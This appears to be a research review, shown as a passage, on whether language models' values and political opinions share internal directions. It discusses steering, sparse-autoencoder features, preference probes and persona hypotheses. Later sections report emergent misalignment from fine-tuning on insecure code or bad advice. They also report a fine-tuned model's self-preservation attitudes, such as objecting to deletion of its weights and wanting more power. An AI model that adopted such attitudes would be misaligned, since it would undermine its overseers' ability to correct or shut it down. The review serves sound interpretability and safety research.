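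They do offer some evidence for a single axis in Gemma's behaviour. In a factor analysis, which looks for underlying scores that explain why answers vary together, one factor accounted for 58 per cent of the variation. But eight factors explained all the variation in the answers to 126 statements, which suggests that the data had only nine rows, one for each prompting condition. Eight of those nine conditions gave the model a partisan role, partisan arguments or both. Such prompts would make answers on different topics vary together whether or not the model has a single axis.

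### Talking points in partisan tweets

Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations used for the partisan probe. It had 32,768 features, eight for each dimension of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. With the older penalty, more than 27,000 features were active on the average input, so Tam switched to TopK with k = 64.

A probe that used these features to predict the party behind a tweet reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the raw activations. Both reached about 0.94 by the final layer, which shows that the autoencoder preserves more of the partisan information in later layers. Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle layers and concentrated in fewer features later. The probe results don't establish this, because k limits how many features are active on one tweet, not how many the probe can use across 190,000 tweets. To show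 that a few features hold most of the partisan information, Tam would have to refit the probe with only the best five or twenty features at each layer.

Of the ten features with the largest weights in the layer-18 probe, Tam recognized five as one party's talking points after reading the 30 tweets that activated each most:

| Feature | Typical content | Top 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
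| 27699 | Republican opposition messages | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 19268 | Voting rights and democracy | 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

These features are broader than single topics but narrower than a general stance. Feature 9036, for example, covers at least four subjects from one side. But the party split can't establish that any of these features tracks stance, because the parties also talk about different subjects. If Republicans tweet about inflation far more often than Democrats, a feature that only detects the subject of inflation will split almost perfectly by party. Tam doesn't report the useful comparison, which is between Republican and Democratic tweets on the same subject.

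Reading only the top 30 tweets can also make a feature seem more specific to one topic than it is. When Tam later ran 84 prompts through the base model, the social-justice feature was active on prompts about abortion and the ACLU, and more weakly on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

Another of Tam's features, 32143, is active on many topics and leans towards one party, but it tracks a style of writing. The 20 tweets that activated it most covered Afghanistan, civil rights, border security and fentanyl, and 18 of them came from Republicans. The tweets shared a format of numbered points and citations of sources.

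### Steering with one talking point

Steering the base model with feature 9036 gives the best sign of a more general effect. The unsteered model continued a prompt about federal diversity programmes by calling them "not only a good idea", but with the feature added it called them "a joke". Tam doesn't list diversity programmes among this feature's subjects, so its influence seems to extend to a new topic. The published examples for the Democratic feature 19268 are less informative, because the base model already wrote favourably about diversity programmes and abortion access without steering.

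In the Instruct model, all five features had zero activation on all 84 prompts. Tam takes this as evidence that alignment training disconnects them from the output. But TopK sets everything outside the top 64 to zero, so a policy feature that ranked 65th would also appear inactive. The Instruct model used only 244 different features across these prompts, compared with 706 in the base model. Features for the format of a chat reply may have filled most of the 64 places each time and displaced weaker political ones.

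### Single features that move several values

Evidence that one feature can affect several opinions is more direct outside party politics. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 17 values, including achievement, religiousness, resilience and social cynicism, in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They multiplied the activations of the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt by 100 at those words. The models then answered a questionnaire while playing invented characters, each with a name, a job and a personality type. An answer in favour of a value scored +1, an answer against it −1, and an unsure answer 0.

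On average, a single feature changed about four values, raising some and lowering others. Giving the model a different character to play changed more, 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. In one published example, feature 1312 in Gemma reversed the model's answers to two questions on achievement, one about whether to continue until everything is perfect and the other about whether to hang around doing nothing. An ambitious person would say yes to the first and no to the second, so the feature can't simply have made the model say yes more often.

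These results are more consistent with several features that each link a few values than with one component shared by all values. They could also come from the size of the change, since multiplying an activation by 100 is a severe disturbance and Kang and colleagues report no comparison with a random change of the same size.

Their measure of consistency is also lenient. For each feature and value, they recorded the shares of characters whose score rose, fell or stayed the same. They then computed the cosine between the three shares in the training data and the three shares in a test with new characters and questions. The mean cosine was between 0.82 and 0.99 for the Llama features they show, and mostly above 0.8 for the Gemma ones. Suppose a feature raised a value for 10 per cent of the characters in training and lowered it for 10 per cent in the test, with no change for the rest. The shares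 would be (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), with a cosine of 0.99 even though the effect had reversed.

A separate measure is more reassuring. Among the questions whose answers changed, about one moved the wrong way for every five changes.

Kang and colleagues also used the scores to infer a graph of which values influence which. When a feature changed a value in Llama, the values downstream of it in the graph changed 74 per cent of the time, and the others changed 46 per cent of the time. In Gemma the figures were 57 and 51 per cent. The Peter-Clark algorithm, which produced the graph, assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the values at once. A shared component would violate this assumption, so an arrow from resilience to achievement could mean either that one affects the other or that the same component changes both.

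### Whether another autoencoder would find the same features

Two sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features, because each starts training from random weights and researchers choose its size and sparsity. A political feature that appears in only one of them might therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

Cho and colleagues used single-word features, where the right answer is known, to test how much this matters. If a feature represents a word, ablating it should lower the model's score for that word more than ablating a comparable control feature does. They ran this test on Gemma-3-1B with two kinds of autoencoder. The expected drop was statistically significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope, but in 18 of 25 with a type called BatchTopK. So even within one model, whether a feature seems necessary can depend on the autoencoder.

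Cho and colleagues also checked how far a word fell in the layer's ranking of likely next words after they ablated its feature. For 96 to 98 per cent of Llama Scope features, the word's rank number at most doubled, presumably because other features carried the same information. The figure was 62 to 71 per cent for Gemma Scope features in the two Gemma-2 models. They tested Llama Scope across all layers only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, so part of this difference may come from differences between the models.

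If even a single word has backup features, a political lean probably does too. Seeing no change after ablating one political feature would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the lean that feature represents. Researchers may need to ablate groups of features, with random groups of the same size and similar activation as a control.

### How a shared direction can disappear into topic features

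Sparse autoencoders can also hide a shared component. Suppose a model has a direction g for guns, a direction t for taxes and a direction s for right-wing lean, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Its activations for four kinds of text are

right-wing on guns = g + s, left-wing on guns = g − s,

right-wing on taxes = t + s, left-wing on taxes = t − s.

This model has a general left-right direction by construction. An autoencoder could describe each text with two active features, one for the topic and one for the lean. It could also learn a separate feature for each of the four combinations of topic and lean, so that each text needs only one active feature. Training that rewards sparsity favours the second solution. In that solution, no feature represents lean across both topics, so ablating "right-wing on guns" would not change the model's answers on taxes.

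The size of the autoencoder affects which solution is practical. Covering 20 topics and two sides takes 22 features if topic and lean are separate, but 40 if each combination has its own feature. An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features has ample room for 40, while a small one is more likely to keep the shared lean as a separate feature. Tam's list of talking points is therefore compatible with a model that has a general left-right direction.

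The shared part would still be detectable in the features' directions. In the example, the cosine between "right-wing on guns" and "right-wing on taxes" is 0.5, while the cosine between "right-wing on guns" and "left-wing on taxes" is −0.5. If features were similar only when they shared a topic, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

Tam's steering figures hint at such overlap. They imply a cosine with the partisan probe of roughly 0.1 for feature 9036 and roughly −0.1 for the Democratic feature 19268, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. But some overlap is expected, because Tam picked these features for separating the parties. Two of the features Tam classed as stylistic overlap with the probe almost as much.

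A stronger test would be to estimate the shared direction from features on several topics, ablate it in a fine-tuned model, and check the model's answers on a topic that none of those features covers. The political studies haven't compared sparse features before and after fine-tuning, but researchers have done so for emergent misalignment and found features that resemble personas.

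## Steering one value or preference and measuring the others

A political direction may represent little more than party affiliation, but choices between ordinary tasks don't divide by party. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a single direction behind a model's preferences among such tasks, from mathematics to fiction. They also tested their probe on whole topics left out of its training data, which the main political studies did not do.

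### From choices to a preference vector

A preference here is a reliable tendency to choose one task over another, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections, which included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They randomised the order within each pair, so a habit of picking the first option wouldn't favour any particular task.

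From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats each choice as a comparison between two noisy values. In its simplest form, with the same noise for every task,

P(model chooses i over j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A task whose utility is 1 higher wins 84 per cent of the time, and one whose utility is 2 higher wins 98 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Researchers can then compare two tasks that never appeared together.

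Next they trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message, before the model has written anything. They call the probe's weights w the *preference vector*. These are the correlations between predicted and measured utilities:

| Model | New tasks on familiar topics | Topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
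| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

For the last column, they divided the tasks into 14 topics, tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 13, and pooled the predictions. The pooled accuracy partly reflects how well the probe ranks whole topics, so its accuracy within a topic such as fiction may be lower. Still, the modest drop suggests that the probe doesn't rely mainly on separate cues for each topic.

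### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A descriptive representation records a property of a thing, while an evaluative one records how favourable the thing is to the model in its current context. In the paper's example, "cold" describes an ice cream and "good" evaluates it. The difference matters because harmful requests have similar wording, so a probe could predict that a model will avoid them just by detecting words about crime.

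Gilg and colleagues changed the model's evaluation while keeping the task the same, by adding instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese.

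They also told Gemma to play an evil character. They gave it 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same topics, each with an answer that did what the user asked, and recorded the probe's scores. The harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the default helpful Assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. As a control, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate network that encodes the text of the conversation. This probe scored the harmful answers lower under both personas, by 3.23 under the default and 1.01 under the evil one. The text of the evil prompt may therefore explain part of the shift in Gemma, but probably not the reversal.

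The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, with a Cohen's d of about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. It seems to represent something broader than a preference for certain tasks, perhaps general approval of both good options and correct claims.

### The size of the steering effect

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's layer 23 activations for the first task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the second. As the strength went from −6 to +6 per cent of the average activation's length, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other wasn't. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

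The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond differently to steering at one layer because its architecture sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. They also found several perpendicular directions that track preferences, so they don't claim that the preference vector is unique.

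A direction that works on every topic doesn't necessarily cause opinions on different topics to be linked. In the steering experiment, the researchers chose which task to boost. Suppose training a model on free-market economics makes it favour tougher sentencing. The preference vector could represent this new approval, but another part of the model would have to produce it. Ablating the vector in the retrained model would then weaken its preferences on every topic, including economics, without restoring its old opinions on sentencing.

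### What carries over between personas

The persona experiments support this interpretation. Gilg and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on the default Assistant to Gemma's activations under six other personas. It predicted each persona's preferences better than the Assistant's own preferences did. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's but at +0.243 with the probe's predictions. The predictions are weak, explaining only about 6 per cent of the variation in the persona's utilities, but a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation.

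Steering carried over much more strongly across the six personas. The same vector raised the average probability of choosing the boosted task from about 0.05 to 0.95. In open-ended conversation, it seemed to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it didn't make the default Assistant measurably evil. The vector therefore seems to strengthen whatever the current persona favours.

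It is less clear whether this sharing persists after fine-tuning, the method that produced coupling in the political experiments. Probes also transferred between versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned into different characters, but they transferred essentially not at all in either direction between the default Qwen-3.5-122B and a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress preferences into a shared space, while larger ones keep them more separate.

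### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values gives more specific predictions about which values should move together. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Someone who values achievement is likely to value power too, while freedom of thought conflicts with conformity. The circle has four broad regions: openness to change, self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature).

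Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether directions inside language models form the same circle. They used a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is

T = cos(18° × k),

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one meant to be neutral. For each value, they derived a steering direction from 200 questions, using seven methods. Four methods start from differences in activations between the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a vector that makes the model favour the value-expressing answer. They then subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, calculated the cosine between every pair and compared the results with T using Spearman correlation.

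These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows by how many percentage points steering raised the base model's preference for answers that express the targeted value.

| Source of the directions | Match with circle, base model | Match with circle, chat model | Gain on targeted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
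| Difference in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Search for favoured answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Search by preference training (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |

The match also improved with model size. With the difference of averages, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B model. The match was weaker in the chat versions.

A correlation of 0.51 is far from a perfect match to Schwartz's circle, although the circle is itself only approximate in human data. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the 190 pairs of values as independent observations, when they come from only 20 directions.

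Some of the match could come from the examples, because many arguments in the dataset have several value labels. The directions for neighbouring values may therefore come partly from the same kind of argument. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the match fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference of averages and from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features. The match without steering fell too, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop. Rewording all the questions and answers made little difference to these two methods, so shared wording is an unlikely cause.

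### Raising one value and measuring the other nineteen

The cosines describe only the directions, so Abootorabi and colleagues also tested behaviour. They steered toward each value in turn and recorded how the model's choices changed on questions about the other 19. Some directions strongly affected all the values, and some values were easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted each direction's average effect and the average effect on each value.

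Because of this subtraction, a value can count as "lowered" even if it rose. In a simplified, invented example, steering toward achievement raises power by 9 points, security by 6 and concern for others by 3. Subtracting the average of 6 leaves +3, 0 and −3, so the adjusted figure for concern for others is negative even though it rose. When the paper reports that steering one value "suppresses opposing ones", those values may have fallen or may only have risen less than average.

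In this relative sense, steering did follow the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues grouped the pairs by their distance on the circle and scored how steadily the average effect declined with distance, where 1 is a perfectly steady decline. The four methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen, and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. The three search methods scored no more than 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama.

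The search methods still raised the targeted value in Qwen by almost as much as the other methods did. A model's preference for one value can therefore increase without its other values changing as Schwartz's theory predicts. The comparison is less conclusive in Llama, where three of the four activation-based methods raised the targeted value by 18 to 20 points and the search methods raised it by only 6 to 8. Stronger steering may partly explain why the pattern was clearer there.

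The subtractions also limit what the experiment can show about a component shared by all 20 values, which would appear in the average direction or the average effect. The analysis removes both, leaving only the differences between values. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so the results suggest that values don't all move along a single axis, but they can't rule out an additional component that affects every value.

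### The entanglement ratio

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, measured how much of steering's effect misses its target. They used two axes from the World Values Survey, which compares people's values across countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, which covers matters such as religion and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression, with economic and physical security at one end and values such as tolerance and political participation at the other. Their *entanglement ratio* is

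E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the targeted axis|.

If steering moves a model 2 points toward secular-rational values and 1.5 points toward self-expression, E is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A ratio of 0 means the other axis didn't move, and 1 means the side effect was as large as the intended one.

They replaced survey questions with 600 dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and recorded the probability of each option. They obtained directions from half the dilemmas by subtracting average activations and tested them on the other half. In a second condition, they combined steering with a prompt that described a person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. The ratios were:

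| Model | Steering alone | Steering with a country profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the human data, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the coupling in the models mirrors this relationship. A correlation and a ratio measure different things, so they can only be compared roughly. If both axes had the same spread, a country 1 point higher on one axis would on average be 0.474 points higher on the other, and a model that moved in the same way would have a ratio of about 0.47. With steering alone, all three models had ratios well above that, so they may couple the axes more tightly than people do. The ratio also ignores the sign of the movement, so on its own it can't show that the side effect went in the direction expected from the human data.

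The measurement method might create some of the coupling. In a separate analysis of how close the models came to each country, Dang and colleagues used a factor analysis of human answers to convert ten scores into positions on the two axes. Such a conversion can let one question affect both axes. For example, attitudes to homosexuality belong mainly to the self-expression axis, but a change in them could also shift a model's position on the secular-rational axis. If the ratios use the same conversion, some of the unintended movement might occur without any change in the model's answers to the other axis's questions.

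The dilemmas are also an imperfect substitute for the survey. Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 people in Vietnam. For six of the ten survey questions, people's answers were significantly related to their choices in the matching dilemmas, but for trust the relationship was the reverse of what was expected.

The ratio varied with the setting of the dilemma. With the country profile, Llama's ratio was 0.36 in legal dilemmas and 0.83 in workplace ones. If one component linked the two axes in every setting, the ratio should vary less. The difference is easier to explain if the axes overlap separately within each setting, though the estimates also vary from country to country.

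### Using geometry to predict side effects

If coupling follows a model's internal geometry, researchers should be able to predict the side effects of steering. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati et al., 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model read short stories and rated them on six emotions after each sentence. The researchers used these ratings to make a low-dimensional map that places emotions close together if they tend to have similar ratings at the same points in the stories. They then steered the model toward each emotion in turn and measured its ratings for all six.

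Steering toward sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closeness of two emotions on the map had a correlation of 0.65 with the effect of steering one on the other. For six story genres, the correlation was 0.42, but part of it may be trivial. The reported p-value of 0.01 fits 36 pairs, which include each genre paired with itself, better than the 30 pairs of different genres. This suggests that the calculation included each genre's effect on itself. Those effects are naturally large and have a distance of zero, so including them would tend to raise the correlation.

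Distances between emotions on the map also correlated at 0.93 with distances from a study in which people rated how pleasant and how arousing emotion words are. This supports the idea that models learn which concepts people associate with each other, and that this is why steering one concept affects related ones.

But side effects also appeared among six arbitrarily chosen concepts with no clear structure. Steering one of these concepts had a weaker effect on the target and a stronger effect on the other concepts. The experiment covers only one model's ratings of stories, so it doesn't show that the same geometry would predict changes in opinions.

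### Political shifts from unrelated steering

Correlations found in humans can't easily explain the results of *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026). The paper steered three models to reduce hallucination, refusal or bias, then measured changes in other behaviour. It measured political views by asking the models to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B to the left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. Across the hallucination experiments, political shifts ranged from 28 per cent left to 25 per cent right.

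If people who stick to the facts in front of them tended to hold particular political views, both models' political views should have shifted the same way. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, because steering along one direction could then affect unrelated properties, and these side effects may differ between models. They didn't test this hypothesis.

Steering might also shift opinions by adding noise. If it made a model choose more randomly, the model's answers would move toward an even split. That could move a left-leaning model to the right, but it could explain Gemma's move to the left only if Gemma initially chose the left-leaning opinion less than half the time.

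Stronger steering tends to cause larger side effects. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this limit, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but its side effects often more than doubled, and the political fluctuations were at their worst. Under the default limit, reasoning scores changed by no more than about 2 per cent, so a political shift can occur without general damage to the model.

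### Emotions, policies and parties

Steering with emotions can also shift political answers. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, using the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website for voters. According to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, the site compares a user's answers to policy propositions with each party's, then gives each party a match percentage and ranks the parties.

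Steering Mistral-7B toward positive emotions pushed its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward negative emotions pushed them to the right. But its ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steering conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions and not partisan identity. If so, this would count against a single left-right axis, because such an axis should affect both.

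But a ranking is a coarse measure. Suppose the model matches one party on 30 of 40 propositions and another on 24. Reversing its answer on a proposition where the parties disagree can narrow the gap by only 2, so three such reversals would produce a tie and a fourth would change the order. If the researchers calculated the ranking from the model's answers, as the website does, a modest shift in policy views could easily leave it unchanged.

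The link between emotions and policies might also come from a tendency to agree. Gilg and colleagues cite a study that found a single axis controlling judgments of value, sentiment and truth in Qwen2.5-14B. If positive emotions make a model agree with more statements, and agreeing is more often the left-wing answer, its policy score will move left without any change in ideology. Testing each proposition alongside its opposite would show whether this is happening.

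Hollbeck and colleagues also steered Mistral between deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results. This changed the model's answers to moral dilemmas as intended but had no detectable effect on either of their two political tests. This result makes it less likely that every successful steering of Mistral changes its political answers.

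The political findings come mainly from this one model. Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89 per cent of the propositions and Gemma-2-9B to 95 per cent, so neither could show much of an effect.

### Whether steering reveals a shared cause

Steering at different strengths can help to separate learned connections from the effects of excessive force. Suppose the scores on values A and B depend on the activation vector h. When researchers add αv to h and α is small, the changes are approximately

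change in A ≈ α(v·g_A) and change in B ≈ α(v·g_B),

where g_A and g_B are the directions in which each score rises fastest. The entanglement ratio is then |v·g_B| / |v·g_A|, which doesn't depend on α. With gentle steering, the ratio should stay the same as the strength changes. If it rises at higher strengths, force is probably adding to the side effect. Some of the ratios from the cultural-values experiment might include such an effect, because steering also reduced Gemma's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 61 to 56 per cent.

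A constant ratio could still come from ordinary overlap. Let g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (0.5, 0.87), both of length about 1. Steering along v = g_A raises A by α and B by 0.5α, so the ratio is 0.5. But a researcher can remove the part of v that affects B:

v − (v·g_B)g_B ≈ (0.75, −0.43).

Steering along this new direction still raises A by 0.75α and leaves B almost unchanged. If this worked across many different questions, the original side effect would come from the chosen direction, and A and B could still vary independently. If no direction could move A without moving B, that would be much stronger evidence that they share a component. The search methods in the Schwartz experiment suggest that values can vary somewhat independently, although the side effects became irregular and didn't disappear.

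The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn from human text that two values are correlated and store that link as a shared component. A link learned from human text should have the same sign in most models, whereas accidental overlap could produce a positive link in one model and a negative link in another. By this standard, the circle of values looks learned, since its pattern appears in both Qwen and Llama, while the opposite political shifts from hallucination steering look accidental.

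Steering directions can also pick up correlations from the examples researchers use to compute them. If arguments for tradition often also appeal to conformity, subtracting average activations produces a direction that contains both. Steering along it will raise both values even if the two could change separately in the model. Researchers could avoid this by balancing the examples, so that half the arguments for tradition support conformity and the other half oppose it.

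Fine-tuning might not move a model along any of these directions. Researchers could train a model to favour achievement and measure the other 19 values without subtracting the averages. If power rose and concern for others fell, Schwartz's circle would predict how values move together under training as well as under steering. If all 19 rose, the model may have learned something more general, such as to prefer answers that express any value.

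## Personas as the shared cause

According to the persona hypothesis, fine-tuning a model on answers about a narrow subject changes the kind of speaker it represents, and the model then expresses that speaker's views on other subjects too.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts the persona explanation with an accumulation account, in which training alters many directions that serve the narrow task, and the broad change is a by-product because some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour. If a persona is responsible, the link between topics should exist before fine-tuning, and blocking the persona should stop the change from spreading to other topics. There would be no reason to expect accumulated side effects to resemble a recognisable character.

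### Opinions that match a speaker

Training GPT-4.1 on the classical-music snob's answers shifted its opinions slightly and in mixed directions. It moved 0.18 to the right on personal relationships, 0.09 to the left on the environment and 0.08 to the left on non-Western politics. The average shift over ten categories was about 0.03 to the right. Graham and colleagues list personal relationships among the subjects on which the snob's voice produced left-leaning views, which contradicts their table.

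When Graham and colleagues put five of the snob's answers in the prompt, the original model moved left on most categories, including by 0.19 on criminal justice. If the examples conveyed the same speaker in a prompt as in fine-tuning, the shifts should at least point in the same direction. They attribute the mismatch to noise in a weak effect, though 0.19 is larger than any of the fine-tuned model's shifts.

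The eight neutral prompts that name a group or topic and ask for an opinion give stronger evidence. This table shows how often three of the fine-tuned copies gave an extreme answer, out of 20 answers per prompt:

| Subject of the prompt | Right-wing economics | Country-music fan | Classical-music snob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Black people | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Asian people | 30% | 100% | 10% |
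| Transgender people | 10% | 75% | 20% |
| Women in leadership | 0% | 30% | 10% |

The economics copy gave much more extreme answers about Jewish people than the country-music copy did, and much less extreme answers about transgender people. Movement along a single left-right axis can't produce this, because the copy that had moved further right should be more extreme about both groups. Twenty answers are enough to rule out chance for gaps this large. But only one copy was fine-tuned on each dataset, and another training run might give a different pattern.

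Habits of speech also carried over to other topics. One copy of the model was trained on 50 pieces of supplement marketing, in which every answer ends by encouraging the user to buy. When a user suggested that the world would be better without landlords, this copy agreed and ended with "Want to join the housing reading group?" It also gave a sympathetic answer to a user who hinted at racial differences. Both answers fit the persona of an eager salesperson who agrees with every customer, but these examples were hand-picked.

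Graham and colleagues also tried telling the original GPT-4.1 only that it was an economist who emphasises market efficiency, using the same description that had produced the training data. This changed the model's tone a lot, but it shifted the model's views on other subjects less, and less coherently, than example answers in the prompt did. So what the hypothesis calls a persona must include more than a job and a way of talking.

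### Models that claim to be conscious

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues studied linked opinions unrelated to party politics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short answers in which the model says it is conscious, mixed with general-purpose examples. They then measured 20 other attitudes, such as whether the model wants memory or objects to people deleting its weights.

Graham and colleagues compared the published results with two ways of prompting the original model. In one, the prompt contained ten of the training examples. In the other, it told the model to pretend to be conscious. These are some of the rates at which the model expressed each attitude:

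| Attitude | Fine-tuned | Ten examples in the prompt | Told to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about humans | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Wants more power | 51% | 87% | 100% |
| Objects to deletion of its weights | 33% | 14% | 100% |
| Is sad when a conversation ends | 24% | 2% | 77% |
| Resents humans | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Mean of all 20 attitudes | 31.5% | 27.4% | 82.3% |

The first two means are close, but the rates for individual attitudes differ by an average of about 14 percentage points. Even so, the examples reproduce the fine-tuned model's pattern much better than the instruction to pretend does. Across the 20 attitudes, the fine-tuned model's rates correlate at 0.78 with the rates for the examples and at 0.36 with the rates for pretending.

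Telling a model to pretend seems to produce a stock character from fiction, who resents humans every time and usually also cares about them. Fine-tuning produced a milder speaker. Researchers therefore can't assume that a persona they name in a prompt is the same as the one a model has learned.

Topic overlap could also explain these results. All 20 attitudes are about AI systems, people or the relations between them, so they are much closer in topic to the training answers than criminal justice is to economics.

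### Emergent misalignment as a parallel

Most of the work on what happens inside the network concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. The code hardly differed, so the intent it implied seems to have caused the effect, as the persona hypothesis predicts.

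Emergent misalignment is a parallel to the coupling of opinions, and its results may not carry over. Judges score it by how harmful a model's answers are, so a model can move only between acceptable and harmful, whereas political training can push a model in either direction from a contested starting point. Prompting also has different effects. Graham and colleagues found that examples of insecure code in a prompt didn't make GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned, while left-wing economics examples did shift its views on other topics. Safety training may stop a model from adopting a harmful persona from a prompt alone, but it may not stop the model from adopting ordinary political opinions that way.

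### One direction in several fine-tuned models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of harmful data learn much the same direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which 18.8 per cent of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. For each of the model's 48 layers, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers. Adding one of these directions to the original chat model's activations made up to half of its answers misaligned.

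The ablation experiments used a smaller fine-tune of the same model, with nine rank-1 LoRA adapters. Ablating each layer's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 11.25 per cent to zero, and ablating a single direction at every layer reduced them to 1 per cent. A direction from this medical model also reduced misalignment from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent in a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, which suggests that the direction represents more than bad medical advice.

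The nine adapters were not all alike. A rank-1 adapter adds

(a·x)b

to the residual stream, where x is its input. The vector a determines when the adapter acts, and b determines what it adds. Two adapters seemed to specialise in medical misalignment, and six others affected misalignment in general. Steering with the two groups separately supported this division. Fine-tuning had therefore produced a narrow change and a broad one together.

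The vectors b complicate the idea that misalignment has a single direction. In a model with only one adapter, b had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the direction computed from average activations, though both could cause misalignment. The changes they produced became more similar in later layers, where their cosine similarity reached 0.42. Directions that look unrelated at one layer can therefore lead to similar behaviour, so a low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that misalignment has different causes in two fine-tuned models.

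### Persona features and persona vectors

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on datasets of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset made it broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers to the same questions didn't.

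The researchers compared the activations of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

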